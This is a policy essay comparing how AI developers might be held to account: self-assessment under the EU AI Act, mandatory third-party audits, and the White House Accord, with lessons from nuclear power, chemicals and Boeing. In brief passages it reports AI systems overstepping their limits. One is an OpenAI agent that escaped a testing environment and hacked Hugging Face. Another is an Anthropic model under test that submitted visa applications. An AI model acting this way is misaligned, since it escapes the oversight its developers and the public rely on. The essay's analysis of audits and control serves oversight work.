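*Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) interprets the AI Act as an attempt at responsive regulation, in which authorities monitor the compliance systems that companies build. The Act contains most of the levels of enforcement, from requesting files to withdrawing a system from the market. The next level for the whole industry would be the Commission's power to extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment software.

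Withdrawal is a believable threat against a ranking tool, because employers can buy another one. It is less believable against a general-purpose model, because a recall would disrupt the thousands of businesses that have built products on it. For frontier developers, the orders and fines in the middle of the enforcement pyramid probably matter more than the prospect of the Commission recalling a model.

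### Nuclear power: inspection by other operators

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. By about 2010 it covered 104 reactors run by 26 companies. Every two years, a team of around twenty people spent two weeks examining each site. About a third were permanent INPO inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the company that owned the plant.

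The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual meeting, its president privately read out every grade to the companies' chief executives, and an executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. The industry's insurer could see the grades and charged plants with better ones lower premiums. The public could not see them, but INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, about serious problems.

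The companies accepted this because an accident at one plant threatened them all. The title of Rees's history of the industry's transformation after Three Mile Island, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes their position. An executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) said the companies knew they would "sink or swim together".

INPO could not get the problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania corrected through peer pressure alone. It needed a public regulator that could close the plant. From late 1984, INPO's private inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. For more than two years INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings, but the company's response did not satisfy it. In 1987 the regulator, the NRC, ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then convened a panel, which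 condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO's founding. INPO's contribution is uncertain, because every operator took part and public regulation changed at the same time. Critics also doubted that the regulator was as strong as this account suggests. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry "to regulate itself". The NRC closed Peach Bottom that same year, however, so it could at least impose a severe sanction when pressed.

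INPO's independence is open to question too. Ellis, who once ran it, lists independence from its board and members among the reasons for its success. But its board consists mainly of utility executives, and the utilities fund it. Its inspectors, however, had no stake in the plant they inspected. The nuclear case therefore supports inspection by an industry's own experts more directly than it supports letting each company judge itself.

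### Chemicals: a programme without sanctions

The American chemical industry also knew that one company's accident could hurt the others. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, public opinion turned against the whole industry. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 recommended management practices. Members set their own targets and reported their progress to the association each year, but outsiders did not check the reports. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

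In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner faster than other companies. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a plant would normally emit each year for its size and branch of the industry. They counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than that, so large plants were not counted as dirty merely because of their size.

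Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers. In the main comparison, they then improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this stricter test had little statistical power because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test provided evidence that membership sped up improvement, though it may not have slowed it either.

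The programme did succeed in another way. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports King and his colleagues' finding that chemical companies' share prices fell less after accidents at other companies once Responsible Care began. Investors may have been falsely reassured by a programme that had changed little, or members may have become better at preventing accidents, which the data on routine emissions would not show. Either way, because one company's accident could lower the others' share prices, companies had a reason to repair the industry's reputation, and they could do that without reducing pollution faster than anyone else.

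In 2005 the association began requiring members to be certified by an outside body. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used data on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either. Defenders of self-assessment can fairly cite both results against the idea that adding an auditor will fix a weak scheme. Both are weaker evidence about audits required by law, where a bad result can lead to a fine or keep a product off the market.

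The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports better results, with members' hazardous air pollutants down 6% since 2017 and nearly 1,200 facilities subject to third-party audits. Without a comparison with companies outside the programme, however, we cannot attribute the fall to it. King concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial evaluation with outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation.

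### Boeing: strong powers and a poorly informed regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the kind of powers that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. It can fine an aircraft maker, refuse to approve a design and ground a whole fleet. It has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because the companies have far more engineers who understand the aircraft.

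Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Software known as MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. An investigation by the US House of Representatives' transport committee, published in 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

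Boeing thus had the knowledge that advocates of self-assessment credit providers with, but the FAA did not get it. An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. This was partly because Boeing's documents did not present the system as a whole. A few dozen FAA employees oversaw about 1,500 people at Boeing with delegated authority.

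The eventual penalties were severe. Regulators grounded the aircraft for about twenty months in the United States and longer elsewhere, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving FAA officials. Boeing's managers could have foreseen that a fatal design fault would be ruinous, but they did not correct this one. A penalty has little effect on people who are confident that nothing will go wrong. In such cases somebody else has to spot the danger, and the FAA could not.

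After the crashes, the FAA took over issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and later did the same for the 787. Congress tightened the rules in 2020, partly by having the FAA approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. In July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue these certificates for both aircraft (Claims Journal, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*, 2026). The decision followed an eight-month review of Boeing's production and quality systems (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026).

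Those certificates cover individual aircraft before delivery, and approving a new design is a separate, harder task. The FAA cleared the largest version of the 737 MAX in October 2026, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights (OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026)). Defenders of delegation can point out that the FAA returned routine work to Boeing even after 346 deaths, presumably because it cannot do everything itself. But it did so only after checking Boeing's aircraft directly for years, and no AI authority has that experience with any provider.

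### Which conditions AI meets

The three industries differed in several ways that could explain their results. The table compares them with two kinds of AI. The entries for AI are rough judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care | Boeing | Hiring tools | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only a little | Probably |
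| Few companies | 26 operators | About 160 members in 1996 | Two large makers of airliners | No | Yes |
| Outsiders can measure performance | Largely | Emissions, yes | Poorly before a crash | Partly | Poorly |
| A regulator can judge the work | Largely, with INPO's help | Nobody enforced the programme's codes | Not in the case of MCAS | Untested | Untested |

The nuclear industry differed from the chemical industry and Boeing in that capable people from outside the company inspected the work, and an authority with the power to close plants could act on what they found. Shared exposure can't be enough to make self-assessment work, since chemical companies had it too, and Boeing's case shows that having few companies isn't enough either. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they give little support to self-assessment where the enforcer has to take the company's word.

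An enforcer could learn what it needs to know about hiring tools fairly cheaply by buying the software and testing it, but having enough staff is a difficulty. In 2021 the Commission expected supervision to require between 1 and 25 full-time employees in each member state, depending on what the country already had. Even 25 people would have to cover exam grading, credit scoring, policing and much else besides recruitment.

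Defenders answer that an authority doesn't need to inspect everyone. It can follow up complaints, inspect some providers at random and punish the worst offenders to deter others. Micklitz and Sartor suggest that authorities should also use AI to process documents and incident reports. That would help a small office find the files that deserve attention, but it would not reveal a fault that the provider never tested for, so officials would still need to test some products themselves.

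Vague requirements make the enforcer's job harder. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, urged the EU to turn the draft Act's vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards around internal checks. Until the missing standards supply such criteria, an authority will struggle to prove that a provider judged its own data too leniently. Defenders of self-assessment can rightly reply that an outside auditor would face the same vagueness.

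Frontier developers look more like the nuclear operators, because there are few of them and an accident at one can cause trouble for the rest. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, the Commission addressed its warning about recalls to AI companies in general. But American utilities mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they could lend each other inspectors without revealing much to competitors. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. They also lack agreed measures of safety as simple as a count of emergency shutdowns.

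Boeing is the hardest case for defenders to answer. They can say that it discredits an understaffed regulator rather than delegation itself, and that outside auditors would also need a competent regulator to supervise them. Both points are reasonable, but they make the case for self-assessment depend on authorities that are largely untested. Raposo (2026) writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels, by delaying the high-risk duties, "only bought (itself) more time".

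That time could also weaken the Commission's original argument, which rested partly on the shortage of auditors in 2021. If certifiers learn to examine AI systems sooner than the national authorities do, the EU will have less reason to let providers assess their own hiring tools.

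## The case for mandatory third-party audits

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that a company should not be the final judge of its own safety, even if it faces severe penalties for getting it wrong. They also expect audits to make companies' claims comparable, reward careful developers and supply expertise that public authorities lack. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly audits of frontier developers, although the law is not yet in force. California and Virginia have worked on who may act as an auditor, but neither requires developers to hire one.

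### Judges in their own cause

A legal maxim holds that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when that company comes to court, even if the judge is honest, because nobody can be sure the shares would have no influence. Supporters of audits apply the same reasoning to the tool for ranking job applicants, because the software company's staff decide whether a gap in how it ranks older and younger candidates is large enough to matter, and their employer's sales depend on the answer.

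Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's internal surveys as a warning. Among employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests inside the company, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Outsiders have less to fear from a developer's managers. British and American government institutes have tested AI models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But these institutes are public bodies, and the companies let them in voluntarily, so their success is stronger evidence for outside examination than for private auditors or a legal duty to hire them.

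An auditor who depends on fees from the company it audits has a stake in the verdict too. Supporters of mandatory audits reply that rules can reduce this dependence, for instance by limiting how much of its income an auditor earns from one client, whereas no rule can remove a company's stake in its own assessment. They are right, but this shows only that an auditor could be more impartial than the company, not that auditors will be.

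### Comparable claims and proof of care

Suppose two frontier developers each announce that their model gives no serious help to cyberattackers. One tested its model for two days, while the other spent two months testing with the safeguards switched off to see the worst its model could do. Customers see the same claim from both developers, but an auditor who ran the same tests on both models could tell them apart. The auditor could also pass on good safety methods from one developer to another.

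Critics answer that assessors do not yet agree on what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Also, if auditors only check whether each company follows its own policy, a company with an undemanding policy will pass easily. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply the law and the industry's best practice as well, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet written sufficiently detailed criteria that everyone accepts. Audits may help to produce such criteria, but the first audits will have to be done without them.

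A credible audit would also help careful companies stand out to buyers who cannot judge a model's safety themselves. Government agencies could insist on audited models. Insurers, some of which have begun to exclude harm caused by AI, could offer better terms for audited models. A developer sued after an accident could use a favourable audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

The law has to require audits because the companies that most need them are likely to be the last to volunteer. Some developers do not need customers' trust. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling its systems. A careless developer can also save time and money by going without an audit, and the rest of the industry will share the blame if there is an accident.

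Cost is another common objection. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, expressed concern in 2025 about a California bill on AI auditors because the industry was still developing and audits were expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a more thorough one $1 million or more, and the most demanding several million dollars a year. A developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on a $1 million audit, so cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. It is a stronger one for small makers of hiring software, although auditing a single ranking tool should cost much less.

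### Auditors in place of missing officials

Supporters also argue that private auditors could make up for the shortage of public inspectors. Governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and to keep up with new kinds of model. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine the companies while the state sets minimum standards, accredits the auditors and punishes negligent ones. They also argue that the state will already regulate AI and use it for national security, so giving it the main responsibility for audits too would concentrate a lot of power in one place.

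Defenders of self-assessment answer, as they do about Boeing, that auditors also need a competent regulator. Supervising auditors costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites a state agency's estimate that running an early version of the state's auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

Proponents reply that a handful of auditors are easier to watch than all their clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. It could pay more than the civil service does, ask a second auditor to repeat some of the work, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This answers only part of the objection, because if the second auditor disagrees with the first, officials will still need their own experts to work out which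 one is right.

There may also be too few auditors to supervise. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". Supporters expect demand to create the supply, as it did for laboratories that test consumer products, such as Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is on 22 billion products a year. Universities could also provide researchers who have many of the necessary skills. But AI auditors will have a year or two to build their expertise, while product laboratories had many decades.

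### What a frontier audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; behaviour the developer did not intend; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harm arising from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

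The auditor examines the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways to make one:

- **Looking at the wrong system.** The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards.
- **Missing a change.** The same model can become more dangerous when the company connects a new tool to it or relaxes a filter.
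- **Testing the parts separately.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that lets it take many steps on its own.
- **Checking only the front door.** Good security on the public service is little help if thieves can copy the model itself from the company's servers and run it without the safeguards.

The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment, so an audit limited to public products could have missed the danger.

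Auditors would look at computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of computing use may reveal a large training run that the company did not mention, and interviews with staff may reveal that the company does not follow its written procedure for delaying a release.

### Four levels of assurance

The plan grades audits by how much confidence a reader can place in their conclusions. The example conclusions paraphrase those in the paper.

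| Level | Time and access | A conclusion the auditor could give | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model and see some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
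| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the models' inner workings, plus logs, decision records and staff | The company's tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties |
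| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The assurance level indicates how thoroughly the auditor checked and how far it had to rely on the company's word, not how well the company performed. An auditor could therefore conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

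Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as the next goal for the most advanced developers. They count among the first examples of limited assurance a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026 they expected moderate assurance to become feasible within months, and thought the two higher levels might become feasible in 2027 if investment came soon.

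This timetable weakens the argument that no one should be the judge in their own case. That principle matters most when a company has a motive to mislead, and only the two highest levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception. An audit that a legislature can require now may catch errors and sloppy work, which would be well worth having, but a dishonest developer could probably still get past it.

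For any audit above the basic level, the auditor needs versions of the model without safeguards, internal risk assessments, records of past incidents and time with employees. Developers worry that this will expose trade secrets or even the model itself. The plan would address this with a practice from company mergers, in which a small team may study a rival's secrets in a sealed-off "clean room". The auditor must also keep its test questions from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass. OpenMined makes software that protects both sides' secrets and has tested it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

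If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Each conclusion would lapse once its assumptions stopped being true. An auditor might review management once or twice a year, look again after a major release or accident, and use software to monitor daily changes.

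### Lessons from older industries

Food producers test at several points, so contamination missed at the dairy may be caught at the factory. When this testing failed in China in 2008, milk powder containing the chemical melamine put thousands of babies in hospital, and many Chinese parents distrusted domestic milk for at least a decade. One company's failure had hurt a whole industry, as in nuclear power and chemicals. Brundage and colleagues also conclude that a single check is not enough. They borrow a practice from computer security, hiring experts to attack a system, because a checklist covers only the weaknesses somebody has already thought of.

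Supporters of mandatory AI audits also point out that many industries accepted strict oversight only after a disaster. The United States, for example, began to require approval of new drugs before sale after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Supporters want AI audits to be required before a disaster happens.

The comparisons have limits, some of which Brundage and colleagues mention. Food inspectors can draw on a century of science about what makes people ill, while the science of AI safety is young. They also describe one mixed system, the EU's combination of manufacturers' declarations and notified bodies, as effective, which supports the AI Act's approach better than it supports audits for everyone.

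### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed 52–5 in the state Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

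The law covers few companies. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit duty applies to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and manage the risks of using them internally.

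The auditor verifies that the developer complies with its own framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. This is useful because companies do not always keep their promises, but it does not establish that the promises are adequate. A company that promises to test once a year whether its model can help with biological weapons could pass the audit by running that test, even if once a year is not enough.

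The Act sets rules for auditors' access to the company and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Violations can lead to civil penalties, but the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the practical duties start by 2028, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026).

### California organises a market for audits

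California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will approve independent verification organisations, the law's name for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must explain their methods and show that they are competent and independent. They may accept normal fees from the companies they assess, but the fees cannot depend on the result.

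*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the full text of the law, states that no developer has to hire an approved auditor or undergo an audit to operate in California. Approved auditors must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, funding and governance, but the law does not require them to send the state any findings about an AI company.

An earlier version of the bill would have given developers a stronger reason to volunteer. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the presumption. Under the final law, an audit that follows the standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. This reduces the benefit to developers but also protects victims if a model was certified carelessly.

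The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit without registering, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The governor's office said the law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

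Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised legislators in Illinois and California, expects a bill in early 2027.

| Law | Who must act | Subject of the check | Who receives the findings | Penalties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
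| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers' compliance | The Act sets rules for reporting and publication | Civil penalties | In force 1 January 2027; most duties start by 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors that want its approval | Auditors' skill, methods and independence | The agency and the legislature, but only about the auditors | Suspension or loss of approval | Procedures due by 1 January 2028 |
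| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts AI audits | Auditors' registration and conduct | A state register lists the auditors | Unregistered auditors may not operate | Signed 9 September 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Ways to license auditors | The legislature | None | Possible bill in early 2027 |

Illinois has created demand for audits, and California is building a supply of auditors. An Illinois audit would be more credible if California had approved the auditor. But California may not have its procedures ready before 2028, when developers will already need auditors for Illinois.

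### The federal draft and Anthropic's bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft that would combine both approaches nationally. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers above the same thresholds as in Illinois to hire a licensed auditor within a year of passage and every six months after that.

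The auditor would check compliance and also judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the draft, safeguards meet this standard if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons development or loss of control. This would close the gap in the Illinois approach, but the judgment is very hard to make. The auditor might have to weigh faster medical research against a small and disputed chance of an epidemic.

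The process would run as follows:

1. The auditor applies to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, and describes the methods it plans to use. The Center grants a licence only if it considers the methods adequate and the auditor independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer gives the auditor unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. The auditor must disclose any significant limits on its work.
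3. The auditor sends its report to the Center. The public has no right to it under freedom of information law, but state attorneys general can ask to receive it.
4. Within 30 days, the developer tells the Center what it will do about the findings, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
5. If new information later undermines a favourable finding, the auditor must report this within seven days.

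A developer that breaks these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center, far more than California's agency expected to spend on its register.

The draft would give auditors strong protection from lawsuits. If a model they had audited caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues explain that some protection may be necessary because an auditor with modest fees and little capital might refuse the riskiest clients for fear of ruin. But under the draft, a careless auditor would owe victims nothing. Its main worry would be losing its licence, so much would depend on whether the Center noticed the carelessness.

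The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about how the models are used after release. This would probably make part of the Illinois Act unenforceable. Both the audits and the ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so a developer might go through only four or five audits.

Anthropic has drafted a looser alternative. On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential text, which the company had been showing to people in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it persuaded a court that catastrophe was imminent. Leaving out the licence would avoid a bottleneck while the profession is small, but it would also remove the state's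 simplest way to get rid of a bad evaluator and leave developers free to look for a lenient one. Safety advocates criticised the bill as too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that companies buy regulation from competing private regulators. These regulators would have a larger role than ordinary auditors, who apply criteria written by others. The government would set a goal, license the regulators and judge them by results, but each regulator would devise its own methods for reaching the goal.

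For the ranking tool, a legislature might set a maximum difference between the scores of older and younger applicants with otherwise identical CVs. One private regulator might test every new version automatically, and another might focus on the training data. The software company would have to choose a regulator but could switch to a cheaper or better one. If officials bought the tools and found larger differences than the law allowed, the regulator responsible would lose its licence.

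Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would apply the industry's expertise to goals that elected governments choose. Competition should encourage these regulators to find cheaper and better methods, which a government office has less reason to do. But they may also compete by being lenient, since companies choose and pay them. The government can prevent this only if it measures the results itself.

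Measuring results is easier for hiring tools than for frontier models, where a bad regulator might avoid a catastrophe for years by luck. The federal draft has the same problem. It lets auditors propose their own methods and requires the Center to revoke their licences if the models they approved prove insufficiently safe, but for the worst risks there may be no proof until an accident happens.

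## Two further positions: voluntary self-policing and examination by the state

The Trump administration and six large American companies have agreed that AI developers should police themselves, with outside auditors but no penalties. Some members of Congress want government officials to test the most dangerous models before anyone uses them. Neither group wants compulsory private audits or self-assessment backed by an enforcer. Both positions mainly concern frontier developers and risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would do little about a biased tool for ranking job applicants.

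### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

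1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
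4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The external auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Because the company decides how its controls are intended to operate, a company with undemanding controls could pass, as it could under the Illinois law. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers sends the findings to the public or the government.

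Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, although the signatories accept that laws may eventually make sense. Desai (2026) points out in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the Accord does not specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and might gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair, since the only condition in the Accord's clause on auditors is that they be "independent".

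At first the Accord had no deadlines either. In December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

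The order of these deadlines is awkward because companies must hire auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

The Accord includes an outside audit but no public authority that can demand the results or punish a company for breaking its commitments. The EU requires no outside audit of hiring tools but places them under an authority that can issue fines. Requiring an audit and having an enforcer are separate choices, and all four combinations exist.

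| Who checks | No public authority enforces the commitments | A public authority can punish failures |
|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, before 2005 | EU self-assessment of hiring tools |
| The company and an outsider | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 |

### The argument over self-policing

Defenders of the Accord can point to its speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas most duties under the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, start only by 2028. Congress has been slower still. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. However, hiring an auditor quickly helps little if the audit can go on indefinitely.

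Voluntary standards are also easier to change. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they can revise these as soon as a new kind of model makes them obsolete, but they can also loosen them just as quickly. A US agency that wants to change a binding rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and give its reasons. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) defends this slower process because open consultation makes it harder for companies to capture their regulator and gives them rules they can plan around.

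Another argument against new duties is that the United States could lose its lead in AI if American developers must wait for permission while foreign rivals need none. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump has made that lead central to his legacy and promised not to "stifle" the technology. The competition argument is a serious objection to lengthy approval procedures but a weaker one to compulsory audits, because the signatories have already promised to pay for audits and a legal requirement need not make them more expensive.

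The companies also say they have their own reasons to be careful. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). But a company can gain trust without deserving it, as chemical companies may have done through Responsible Care.

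The signatories disagree on how much the Accord achieves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start".

Two weeks before the signing, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in a letter urging Senate leaders not to rely on such promises. They wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and asked for government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. *Newsweek Questions "Morally Binding" White House AI Accord* (2026) summarises a blunter commentary arguing that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms.

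These critics have a good point about companies that refuse to cooperate. If a signatory's auditor finds a serious danger and the board decides to release the model anyway, the Accord provides no next step. Developers that never signed it have not promised an audit at all. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, peer pressure did not work until the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The administration soon went beyond moral pressure. According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), on 9 October, ten days after the signing, it began requiring AI companies to report security incidents and correct the causes, but did not specify penalties. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force acted after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

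More rules may follow. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to work out how the government should handle AI. Its answers are due around mid-February 2027, possibly before any auditor hired under the Accord has finished. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

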